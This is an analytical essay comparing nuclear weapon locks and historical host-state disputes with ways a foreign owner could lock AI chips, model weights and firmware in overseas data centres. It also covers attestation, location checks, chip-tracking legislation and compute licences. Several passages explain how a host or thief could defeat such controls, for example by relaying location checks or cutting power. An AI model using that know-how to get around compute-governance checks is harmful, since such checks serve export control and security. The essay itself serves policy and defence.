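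One of Bellovin's colleagues asked the Kennedy Library for the memorandum. The released copy did not mention public-key cryptography, but Bellovin noticed a sentence in the middle of a censored passage, in which Wiesner had written that the new equipment "would certainly deter unauthorized use by military forces holding the weapons". *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Peterson, 2013) reports from a lecture that Bellovin thought the word "deter" implied a way to prove afterwards who had ordered a launch, as a digital signature does.

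One word is weak evidence for this. A lock that takes time and tools to force might also deter soldiers, whether or not it leaves a record of who tried. Bellovin himself was cautious, answering "Yes and no" when asked about the connection (Bellovin 1999, *The name of "RSA"*). By 2004 he had found no sign that permissive action links use public-key cryptography, and he considered their codes too short for it. Engineers built a public-key prototype in the late 1980s, but the military never deployed it.

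His remaining hypothesis is that the need to authenticate arming codes led the NSA to invent digital signatures. The agency's historians have not claimed this. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's Center for Cryptologic History, credits Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper with introducing both public-key cryptography and digital signatures. Unless the government releases more records, the hypothesis remains plausible but has little evidence behind it.

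### Why installation took so long

Many senior officers did not want the locks. General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to become NATO's supreme commander, told the joint committee in 1962 that the locks were useful where foreign forces might get hold of American weapons, but he objected to rushing them onto weapons wholly in American hands. He said communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and troops might be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the codes.

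Holifield shared some of this concern. According to the Department of Defense, his group recommended locks on all weapons in NATO Europe, but in 1962 he said the White House had gone further than the committee expected. He saw no need for locks on American ships. Kennedy's advisers also wanted the United States to treat its allies uniformly, and putting locks on American weapons as well as those for allied forces fitted that policy.

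Bellovin (2025) writes in *When your security is too secure* that senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and saw his order requiring the locks as a sign that he distrusted the American military. Bellovin says they were wrong, because the order arose from worries about host countries and about Soviet-led forces overrunning bases. He is right about the origins, but Wiesner's third objective explicitly included preventing misuse by American forces.

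According to Bellovin, the generals dropped their opposition to the locks when they realised that locked weapons could be placed closer to the front, since the Soviets could not use any they captured. The arsenal grew as the locks were introduced, with the number of tactical nuclear weapons in Western Europe rising by 60 per cent between 1961 and the end of 1963.

Wiesner's timetable called for all the locks to be in place by August 1964, but in 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap for bombs. Some of those locks were in service as late as 1987. Naval weapons at sea had no permissive action links, because no foreign troops were near them and it was hard to get messages to submarines.

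Even a working lock depends on the people who set the code. Long-range missiles in the United States had a related coded switch, and by Bellovin's account the military set the code to eight zeros. He says the military introduced real codes after Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Congress about the zeros. The officers responsible cared more about being able to launch than about preventing an unauthorised launch, so they complied with the order for a coded switch in a way that defeated its purpose.

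### What the lock does not do

A permissive action link can prevent thieves from using a stolen bomb as built, which gives the owner time to recover or destroy it. It does not prevent the theft itself. A group strong enough to overpower the guards could take a locked bomb, and the plutonium or highly enriched uranium would still be inside even if the weapon's mechanism were ruined.

How much this time helps depends on who has the weapon. Terrorists on the run might have days before soldiers find them. A host government that seized a base could keep the bombs in its own laboratories for years, and the United States might have to go to war to get them back. Besides locks, Holifield's group therefore asked for better means of evacuating weapons in an emergency and more staff trained to handle them after an accident.

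The lock also does not protect the secrets of a weapon's design. The group also recommended shielding weapons against radiography, which can reveal their internal structure. The Atomic Energy Commission was worried enough about this kind of leak to oppose sending some high-yield bombs to allied forces in 1962.

A valid code works whether or not the person entering it is entitled to use it. In a crisis, commanders who fear losing contact with headquarters have a reason to ask for the codes early, and once they have them, the lock offers no further protection. The Soviet Union declined the technology when the United States offered it in 1971, preferring to rely on what Bellovin quotes as "people watching people who watched still other people". Its system divided control among the armed forces, the KGB and a political officer.

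### What a chip lock would have to copy

Bellovin ends his 2004 lecture by advising computer security designers to find the one path that every use must take, and block it. In a bomb, that path runs through the arming system. An AI chip's lock would have to block something the chip cannot run without. A lock in ordinary software would not be enough, because whoever controls the data centre could replace it.

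Bellovin points out that an attacker who takes apart a permissive action link should not be able to learn how to arm the weapon, so the secret that opens the lock should be kept outside the device. With digital signatures, an AI chip could store only the public key, which is enough to check the owner's permission but not to forge it. Designers would still have to prevent an attacker from replacing the stored key.

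An attacker who forces the lock should also lose what it protects. This is harder to ensure with chips than with bombs. Someone who steals a bomb has one or a few to experiment on, while a host that seizes a data centre could ruin hundreds of chips looking for a method that works on the other hundred thousand. A chip lock therefore needs to limit what an attacker can learn from each chip, as well as ruin the chip when someone tampers with it.

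A weapon that receives no code stays locked. A chip lock on the same principle would stop the chip when its permission ran out, even if a cut cable or a failure at the owner's headquarters had prevented renewal. Lemnitzer's objection is stronger for chips, because customers would use them every day.

Later permissive action links accepted more than one command, which would be useful for AI chips too. An owner with chips in several countries would want to disable a seized site without stopping the others. It would also need to change the codes remotely, to cancel any that a former employee or a deposed government had learned without bringing the chips home.

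## What happened when owner and host fell out?

Historians know of no case in which a host state seized an American nuclear weapon. But hosts have often quarrelled with Washington, and during a few of those quarrels American officials feared losing control of the weapons. The best evidence comes from declassified papers on France, Greece and Turkey, although censors have blacked out some of the most important passages.

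### France, 1959

In 1959 the US Air Force had fighter-bombers at French airfields, but President Charles de Gaulle would not let it store the aircraft's nuclear warheads there. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records Secretary of State Christian Herter telling Eisenhower that the aircraft were useless without the warheads. Herter mentioned seven squadrons, while later papers list nine and press reports give a total of about 200 aircraft.

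The French prime minister, Michel Debré, told Herter that de Gaulle's consent depended on a formal three-power arrangement with the United States and Britain, equal standing for France as a nuclear power, and American support in Algeria, where France was fighting an independence movement. Eisenhower and Herter agreed that these demands were unrelated to the warheads. But the Americans needed French permission, so de Gaulle could attach whatever conditions he liked.

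De Gaulle also wanted control of the bombs themselves. Time's *NATO Difficult Partner* reported that he would accept a stockpile only if the French government controlled it, and Fackler (1959), in *De Gaulle and the nuclear key*, described this as a demand for a "second key". In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1959), a French diplomat explained that de Gaulle expected Washington to hesitate to use its weapons to defend Europe once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. He also had a personal grievance. Prospect's *The way we were* recounts a 1958 briefing at which he asked General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, where the American nuclear weapons in France were. Norstad said he could answer only in private, but still refused when the two were alone.

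Eisenhower had some sympathy for de Gaulle. According to another US State Department memorandum, he told Norstad in June 1959 that the United States was willing to give its allies control of the weapons "to all intents and purposes" and keep "titular possession only". On that view, de Gaulle was holding out for a formal right to something that allies already had in practice. Norstad replied that giving weapons away would cause trouble around the world.

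The United States responded by moving the aircraft. Norstad first sent them in groups of 18 to stand on alert in West Germany, with 36 there by early June and 18 more to follow. For the longer term, he planned to send three fighter squadrons to Germany and six to Britain. Germany had no spare room, so three reconnaissance squadrons already there would also go to Britain. He rejected the Netherlands as too expensive. He wanted the move to take about six months and to avoid any sign of anger. He also planned to leave caretakers at the French airfields to keep NATO's claim to them.

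According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, Norstad told the allies of his plan on 11 June and Washington announced its decision on 8 July. CVCE's *France and NATO* (1997) links the move directly to the French refusal. According to a US State Department record of a meeting that June, Robert Murphy, a senior American diplomat, concluded that French "real estate is not always indispensable".

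Participants at the same meeting also discussed terms for equipment that could not be flown out. If France received nuclear launchers for its troops in West Germany, Norstad wanted a guarantee that the units would stay committed to NATO or that the United States could take the launchers back. He also said that senior French officials accepted American stockpile rules for those troops, which means the quarrel was about American control on French soil.

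De Gaulle refused the warheads before they arrived, so no bomb was ever in danger. The United States moved its squadrons out of France, at some inconvenience to itself. Norstad predicted that the move would not change de Gaulle's mind, and in March 1966 de Gaulle announced that all NATO troops must leave France by April 1967.

### Turkey's first coup and the Jupiters

American officials worried about Turkey from the start. In 1959 Henry Owen, a planner at the State Department, warned that Jupiter missiles would be hard to recall "if an irresponsible Turkish government came to power". The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, included his memorandum in the papers on Turkey it published in 2019.

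Turkish officers overthrew their government in May 1960. Later that year, staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy told the State Department that the leaders of such a coup might seize a poorly protected weapon and use it to threaten their rivals. The staff had heard that General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, twice came close to ordering every nuclear weapon out of the country. Norstad denied it. He said officers had only checked that the routine evacuation plans were up to date, and that he had not known about the check at the time. The accounts differ on how alarmed the commanders were, but in both, the response to a coup was to fly the weapons out.

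The United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and hid the reason from its ally. To end the crisis, Kennedy had secretly promised Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would withdraw them. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told his Turkish counterpart, Ilhami Sancar, that Washington had refused to discuss the Jupiters with Moscow as part of a settlement, and that submarines in the Mediterranean would do the job better. Sancar answered that the real issue was Turkey's confidence in its ally. Turkey had no way to keep the missiles' American warheads or to learn why it was losing them.

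### Cyprus, 1974

On 15 July 1974 Greece's military junta engineered a coup in Cyprus, and five days later Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey both hosted American nuclear weapons, some of which still had no permissive action links. Washington feared that the two countries were about to fight each other.

*The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, an official US Department of Defense history, describes an order that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave as Turkish troops landed in Cyprus. The order covered aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. Censors removed the key words, but the rest fits an order to move nuclear warheads from the aircraft and missiles into storage. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the British foreign secretary during the crisis that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured".

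On 21 July Schlesinger and Kissinger argued over a further step, which the censors have also removed from the record. Schlesinger thought the Soviets would regard it as "quite a plum", a remark that would fit a withdrawal of either nuclear weapons or other forces. That afternoon Washington gave both governments 12 hours to accept a ceasefire or face a consequence that remains secret, and both accepted.

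That week the Greek junta commandeered a merchant ship towing ten barges of American conventional munitions and unloaded all ten in Greece, although three were meant for Turkey. The junta was desperate enough to do this, but there is no sign that it tried to take American nuclear weapons.

After the junta fell, the new civilian government pulled Greek forces out of NATO's military command in August because the alliance had failed to stop Turkey. But Greece kept its place in the Nuclear Planning Group, which gave it a say in nuclear policy, and the American bombs stayed in Greece.

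### The embargo and the Turkish shutdown, 1975

Congress then punished Turkey for using American weapons in Cyprus by cutting off military sales and aid from 5 February 1975. Turkey got 90 per cent of its equipment from the United States. American intelligence analysts expected the Turkish air force to stop being effective in about six months and the navy to suffer badly within nine. They thought the army could keep its units running for up to a year. Turkey was also paying instalments and storage fees on 24 fighter jets it could not collect.

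Turkey made no concessions over Cyprus. When the House of Representatives refused on 24 July to ease the embargo, Turkey cancelled its 1969 defence agreement with Washington. It also suspended American operations at four major intelligence sites and a navigation station, but left Incirlik open for NATO operations.

On 9 August President Gerald Ford discussed the nuclear weapons with Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Brown said that during the takeover "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently meaning the weapon storage sites. An American officer at a site who lost contact with the outside had "the discretion to start shooting", and Brown wanted to limit that discretion to an obvious raid. Schlesinger suggested telling the Turkish government that there had been some "mistake" and then removing the weapons, to avoid a "nasty incident".

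Turkey made no move against the weapons, and Brown thought the Turks had behaved responsibly. The immediate danger came from nervous guards, who had permission to fire on allied soldiers who might only have been lost. A lock inside the bomb would have let the Americans hold their fire for longer, because intruders who reached a weapon could not have used it quickly.

Turkey did far more damage by closing the other sites. The United States lost more than 80 per cent of the information on Soviet missile tests that it had collected in Turkey, which made up 15 per cent of its information on those tests from all sources. Its information on Soviet forces around the Black Sea fell by half. Congress eased the embargo in October, but Turkey kept the sites closed until the embargo ended in 1978.

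Schlesinger complained that the Turks had discovered "their blackmail power over U.S. facilities". Each side had cut the other off, and neither got what it wanted quickly. Turkey shut the listening posts, whose loss hurt Washington every day, but never touched the locked weapons, which it could not have used. A data centre is more like a listening post, because its owner would also feel its loss every day.

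### How the bombs left Greece

The American bombs stayed in Greece for more than 25 years after the Cyprus crisis. Andreas Papandreou became prime minister in 1981 after promising to remove the American bases, but in 1983 he signed an agreement that kept them. The last bombs left without a Pentagon announcement early in George W. Bush's first term, according to the Associated Press' *Nuclear weapons gone from Greece*, which relied on research by the defence analyst William Arkin and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group.

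The Associated Press called Greece the first NATO ally to be completely cleared of nuclear weapons, but the last American warheads had left Canada in 1984. Arkin thought the withdrawal from Greece could unravel the policy of sharing the nuclear burden among allies, but five other host countries still have bombs in 2026. Washington could easily spare the Greek stockpile because hundreds of American bombs remained elsewhere in Europe. Kristensen (2005), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe*, put them at more than 80 per cent of the active tactical B61s in the US arsenal.

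The United States removed its bombs from Greece at a calm moment, and this caused no crisis. Greece kept a reserve role in the nuclear mission, and neither government had to accuse the other of anything.

### Incirlik, July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The rebels refueled their fighters with tanker aircraft from Incirlik air base, which held about 50 American nuclear bombs. After the coup failed, police arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, who had reportedly asked the Americans for asylum and been refused.

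The Turkish government closed the airspace around the base and cut off its electricity to stop any remaining plotters from using it. Chatham House, a London research institute, reports that the nuclear weapons depended on back-up power for five days. Back-up generators powered the vaults' electronic monitoring, including motion detectors and video cameras, but they needed fuel, and a longer blockade would have forced the Americans to negotiate for it.

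The elected government cut the power during a dispute with its own officers. Even so, the cut could have left the American guards without lights, without anyone touching a fence or a vault. The airspace closure also meant the bombs could not be flown out, at least for a while.

Nobody is known to have approached the vaults, so the coded locks were apparently never tested. If General Van's men had taken a bomb, they would have needed the code to use it, but they could have held it hostage even without the code. The American guards would also have had to fight soldiers from the force that was supposed to protect the perimeter.

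Months before the coup, the United States had evacuated military families from the base at Incirlik because of the threat from the Islamic State group. Proto Thema's *Hey NATO, let's move those 50 US thermonuclear weapons out of Turkey* (2017), a commentary in a Greek newspaper, argued that new fences were not an adequate response to that threat. Turkey's relations with other allies were also worsening, and a diplomatic dispute led Germany to withdraw its forces from Incirlik in 2017. Proto Thema's *Concerns raised over military presence, nukes stored in Turkey* (2017) reported that a former senior NATO official wanted the bombs removed because of instability in Turkey and across its borders.

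The subject came up again in October 2019, when Turkish troops attacked US-backed Kurdish forces in Syria. Proto Thema's *US reviewing options for pulling nuclear bombs out of Turkey* (2019) reports that American officials reviewed plans for removing the bombs. Erdoğan had recently complained that other countries had nuclear weapons while Turkey could not, and a withdrawal might have strengthened his case for a Turkish bomb. The Americans left the weapons in place, and Kristensen and colleagues found signs in 2023 that the nuclear mission at Incirlik was continuing.

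### Intruders in Belgium and the Netherlands

The host normally maintains the outer fences and their sensors. An American review in 2008 found that security standards varied between the bases and most needed more resources to meet US requirements. Chatham House points out that Washington can do little about this except spend its own money and press the host to do more.

In early 2010 Belgian peace activists climbed the fence at Kleine Brogel, walked among the aircraft shelters and filmed themselves until a Belgian soldier stopped them. Outside researchers concluded from the film that the bombs were kept in a different group of shelters. The activists carried no equipment that could have opened a vault, but they showed that the outer barrier could fail for long enough to let a more dangerous group get close.

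After the attacks in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016, investigators learned that Islamic State operatives had been watching nuclear sites in Belgium. In the best-known case, they secretly filmed a senior official from a civilian research centre, which is weak evidence of a plan against the air base. The concern is still reasonable. Andreasen, Williams and colleagues (2018) advise NATO to assume that terrorists want to attack or steal the bombs, in *Building a Safe, Secure, and Credible NATO Nuclear Posture*.

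More recent intrusions have involved drones. In early November 2025 Belgium's defence minister, Theo Francken, reported drones over Kleine Brogel on several nights and suspected spying. Later that month Dutch soldiers fired at drones reported over Volkel and found no wreckage. A drone could film guard routines or the preparations for moving weapons, though it can't steal a bomb from an underground vault.

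### Why no host took a bomb

The lock cannot explain all of this restraint. Some weapons in Greece or Turkey had no lock in 1974, when the danger was greatest, and France never had warheads on its airfields that it could seize. The hosts also had little use for a stolen bomb. De Gaulle was building his own, which he tested in February 1960. Turkey wanted American spare parts in 1975, and stealing a nuclear weapon would have ended any hope of getting them.

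Dependence on the United States was probably the stronger restraint, although it did not make Turkey leave Cyprus or keep the intelligence sites open. It may have kept Turkey from seizing the weapons, which would have turned a dispute over aid into a confrontation with the country that protected it from the Soviet Union. The American guards added to that risk. They were too few to defeat a host's army, but an attack on them would have been an attack on the United States.

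The danger was also smaller because the Americans could remove weapons from a country before a dispute became serious, as they had moved the aircraft from France. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and the former senator Sam Nunn argue in their foreword to the study by Andreasen and colleagues that the United States could withdraw all its bombs from Europe without losing any nuclear capability, because it can reach the same targets with other weapons.

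Withdrawing the bombs requires a runway and permission to fly, and the host controls both. In 1975 Schlesinger's cover story would have worked only if Turkey had accepted it. In 2016 Turkey closed the airspace just when the Americans had most reason to leave. Withdrawing early avoids that problem but shows the host that its ally no longer trusts it. This may be why American officials planned withdrawals in 1960, 1975 and 2019 but left the bombs in place each time.

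The record is also biased towards restraint, because the United States chose hosts that already depended on it and had usually been its allies for years. It is therefore poor evidence of how a host with weaker ties to the owner would behave. The closest case is Ukraine, which never agreed to the arrangement and feared the owner more than any other country.

### Ukraine, 1991 to 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China had together. Most were on 176 intercontinental missiles, and the rest were for 44 heavy bombers. There were also several thousand smaller tactical weapons, which the Soviet military had already begun moving to Russia. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, halted the transfers in March 1992 because he could not be sure that Russia was destroying the weapons.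 He soon relented, and the last tactical weapons left that May.

The strategic weapons were harder to remove. In December 1991 the former Soviet republics agreed that Russia's president would decide on any launch with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Moscow kept the launch codes and the communications that carried them. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, had therefore been promised a veto but had no reliable physical way to enforce it, much like the European allies.

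Ukraine had an advantage no NATO host has had, because the troops around the weapons were on its soil with no foreign army to back them. In April 1992 Kravchuk claimed administrative control of the strategic forces in Ukraine. His government also pressed officers in those forces to swear loyalty to the new state, and many did, so guards who had served the owner could now answer to the host. In July 1993 the Ukrainian parliament declared the weapons Ukrainian property.

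After that, the codes were the main technical obstacle to Ukraine using the weapons. A widely repeated estimate is that Ukraine would have needed 12 to 18 months to gain full operational control, though this depends on what counts as control. Ukrainian engineers had helped build some of the missiles and their guidance systems, so they might have been able to replace the Russian command links. They would also have had to choose new targets, and missiles designed to reach the United States were poorly suited to hitting nearby Russian cities. The bombers' cruise missiles would have been more useful against Russia, if Ukraine could have unlocked and reprogrammed them.

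Keeping the arsenal for decades would have been even harder. Russia designed and made the warheads, and their parts wear out. Ukraine had no facilities for producing weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, and it would have had to build an industry to maintain or replace the warheads while its economy was collapsing. Ukraine could still have gained control of the weapons despite the codes, but only slowly and visibly, which gave Russia and the United States time to apply pressure.

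The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, because its conventional army could not hold off Russia and no other country would reliably defend it. Opponents replied that trying to take control of the weapons could provoke the Russian attack they were meant to prevent, and that the United States would isolate Ukraine for the attempt.

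Kravchuk's government bargained instead, and its leverage came mainly from what the United States and Russia wanted. Washington wanted the Soviet Union to have only one nuclear successor, and Russia refused to bring START I, a major treaty on reducing strategic weapons, into force until Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In November 1993 the Ukrainian parliament approved START I with conditions that would have left most of the warheads in Ukraine. The vote pushed the other two governments towards a better offer.

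Presidents Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and Kravchuk settled the main terms in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, and Russia would send back reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the cost. Ukraine also received relief from some of its debts to Russia, and in March Clinton raised American aid to $700 million, about half of it for dismantling weapons. These were substantial gains for Ukraine, which was short of energy and money and could not fire the weapons.

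Kravchuk got much less security than he wanted. Under the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The document did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine if one of the three broke its word. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same day, and the last warheads left for Russia by June 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, long after Ukraine had given up the weapons that had led the three governments to negotiate.

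## What in an AI data centre can be locked from outside?

An owner abroad can lock only the parts of a data centre that depend on a secret kept elsewhere. These can include the model weights, the firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip) and, if the manufacturer builds in the right circuits, the chip's ability to compute. The host state controls everything else, because the data centre is on its territory. Ukraine was in a similar position after 1991, when it had the missiles and many of the engineers but Moscow had the launch codes.

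As of December 2026, a company can buy equipment that locks a model's weights, and Nvidia offers software that reports where its chips are. Locks that would stop the chips from working exist mostly as designs.

### The parts and who controls them

| Part | What the host can do | What the owner can lock from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Enter, occupy or close the site | Nothing |
| Power | Cut the supply, or keep it on after a seizure | Nothing lasting; people on site can override a remote shutdown |
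| Cooling | Cut off water, or run the equipment itself | Nothing lasting, for the same reason |
| Network | Cut or tap the cables | The content of the traffic, by encrypting it |
| Chips | Run them, open them or carry them away | Their use, if the manufacturer has built in a lock |
| Firmware | Try to load an altered version | The right to change it, through a signature that the chip checks |
| Model weights | Copy the files | The ability to read them, by encrypting them and keeping the key abroad |
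| Staff | Question, pressure or arrest them | Their passwords and access rights |

The host can stop all work at the site by cutting the power, without any cryptography. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which studies how states might enforce an international agreement on AI, treats a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort because a facility's operator can cut the power to all its chips from one point. On foreign soil the host controls that point, as Turkey showed when it cut the electricity to Incirlik air base in 2016. But a host government that wanted to use the chips would leave the power on, and the owner could do little about it.

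The host also controls the cables, so it can block an owner's shutdown order by disconnecting the site. The owner can avoid this problem by using a permission that expires by itself, which works even if the site is disconnected.

An AI chip checks the manufacturer's signature before it loads new firmware, so a company such as Nvidia holds the signing key. A cloud company that owns a data centre full of Nvidia chips depends on Nvidia to lock their firmware.

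Even without a lock, an owner that runs the site's software can see from its billing records which chips a customer used, for how long, and how much power and bandwidth the job took. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative, and it grades billing records as currently deployable. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from power and network readings, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. They tested it on cooperative systems, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

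Such records help an owner catch a customer who is misusing the compute. They are much less useful after a seizure, because the host would then be running the systems that produce them. The host can get its own information from the electricity meter, but power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would give a false alarm.

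### Locking the weights

Companies already encrypt files in storage and in transit. But a chip has to decrypt model weights before it can use them, and anyone who controls the server could then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting data only inside a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which even an administrator with full control of the server cannot read.

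Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI*, a white paper, describes how the key reaches the protected area. For a model owner with weights at a foreign site, the process would run as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the weights at home and sends the encrypted files to the site.
2. A server at the site starts a protected area and loads the software that will run the model.
3. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed report containing fingerprints of the software that is running.
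4. An attestation service outside the server checks the report against a list of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, a key broker service sends the decryption key directly into the protected area, which decrypts the weights there.

A fingerprint here is a short number calculated from a piece of software. Changing one character of the software changes the number, so an altered version fails the check. The signature shows that the report came from genuine hardware and that nobody edited it on the way.

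The owner has to keep the attestation service and the key broker outside the host country's control. Otherwise, officials there could order a local operator to add a doctored program to the approved list, and that program could copy the weights once it had the key.

The arrangement can also protect the host. Nvidia describes three parties who do not trust one another: the company that owns the model, the customer who supplies the data, and the operator of the servers. A ministry in the host state could send confidential records to an American model, and neither the model's owner nor the operator could read them, provided the approved software does not pass them on.

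Nvidia includes confidential computing in a validated design, a tested blueprint for building AI systems. In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips, which the largest models need. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would add this, and it now says that the validated design supports frontier models, the most capable ones. Nvidia's white paper deals with running finished models, which is what most customers of a data centre abroad would want to do.

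Encryption could extend to the links between chips as well. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this would let an outsider verify which chips are working together. The encryption could also limit how many chips can connect, which would make it harder to train a large model on chips rented for small jobs.

With confidential computing, a model's owner cannot take back a key it has already released. In a seizure, the owner could refuse to release the key again, and any server that restarted would need it because memory is erased when the power goes off. A host that kept the servers running might therefore keep using the model for a while, although it could not copy the weights. Owners could shorten that time by writing software that has to request the key again every few hours.

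The other, larger gap is that confidential computing protects what is on the chips but does not lock the chips themselves. The new occupants could erase the servers, install their own software, and train a model from scratch or run an open-weight one.

### Checking where the chips are

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that never leaves it and sends back the result. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. If the round trip took *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

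distance = (speed of light × *t*) ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives four milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It is usually much closer, because signals in optical cables travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip needs time to compute the signature.

A cheat can delay a chip's reply, making the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed the reply up to make it seem nearer. Landmarks therefore have to be close to the approved site. A slow network can make a chip at the approved site fail the check. A thief who extracted the chip's private key could pass the check by leaving a small device at the approved site to answer for the chip while it worked somewhere else.

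Nvidia introduced its own location-checking software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates location from communication delays and operating data sent by the servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

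Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about half of one per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI, a research group, has counted worldwide. It depends on customers to install the software and keep it running, and Nvidia says it will continue to send people to customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

The main purpose of these location checks is to catch smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled. Location checks are less useful to an owner worried about seizure, because a host that took over a building would probably leave the chips where they were, and they would all pass.

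Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which a chip stops working unless it can verify that it is near a trusted landmark. That would disable chips that somebody had carried away. It would also let whoever runs the landmark stop a whole site by switching the landmark off. But the landmark has to be close to the chips, so in a large country it would usually be on the host's territory, where the host could seize it too.

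### The American tracking bill

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In July lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing protested (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

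The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

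On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the first time that day, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. By 4 December Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it.

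The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including site inspections, company statements and signals from the chip itself, so it might not require a location signal from every chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the committee's version at length. That version gives the department one year after enactment to require a basic mechanism, up to two years from enactment to assess stronger ones, and two more years to require those if it chooses. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

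Rehman also objects that the text asks for "periodic" audits. An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips back before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice.

Under the committee's wording, the requirement applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would probably reach American companies that ship chips to their own data centres abroad. The quoted provisions require proof that chips have not gone to a forbidden destination, and reports when that proof fails or somebody tampers with the mechanism. They do not require a chip to stop working, so the bill would help an owner find out that chips had left a site but would do little to prevent their use.

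One of the other two bills deals with another kind of evasion, in which Chinese companies rent advanced chips in overseas data centres over the internet. Nvidia says it is applying new Commerce Department rules on such remote access worldwide. These rules depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. If one provider turns a customer away, the customer can split the work among several others, so Ansari sees coordination between providers as the hard part.

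### Operating licences

An operating licence would lock the chip's ability to compute. The chip would contain circuits that let it run only while it has a valid licence signed by the key holder. O'Gara and colleagues call this "offline licensing", because the chip checks the licence itself and needs no constant connection. Somebody could carry the licence to the site on a memory stick.

James Petrie, who also co-wrote the flexible-guarantees report, has published one of the most detailed designs, which Ansari summarises. It would work in this way:

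1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the key holder.
2. The key holder signs a message containing that number and an allowance of computation.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the factory has written permanently into it.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip adds the allowance to its balance, and each operation reduces the balance.
5. When the balance reaches zero, the chip stops until it gets a new licence.

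The chip generates a different random number each time, so a host cannot reuse an old licence. Counting operations also avoids the need for a tamper-proof clock inside the chip, which a licence with an expiry date would require. O'Gara and colleagues list protected clocks, counters and power sources among the components that such schemes might use.

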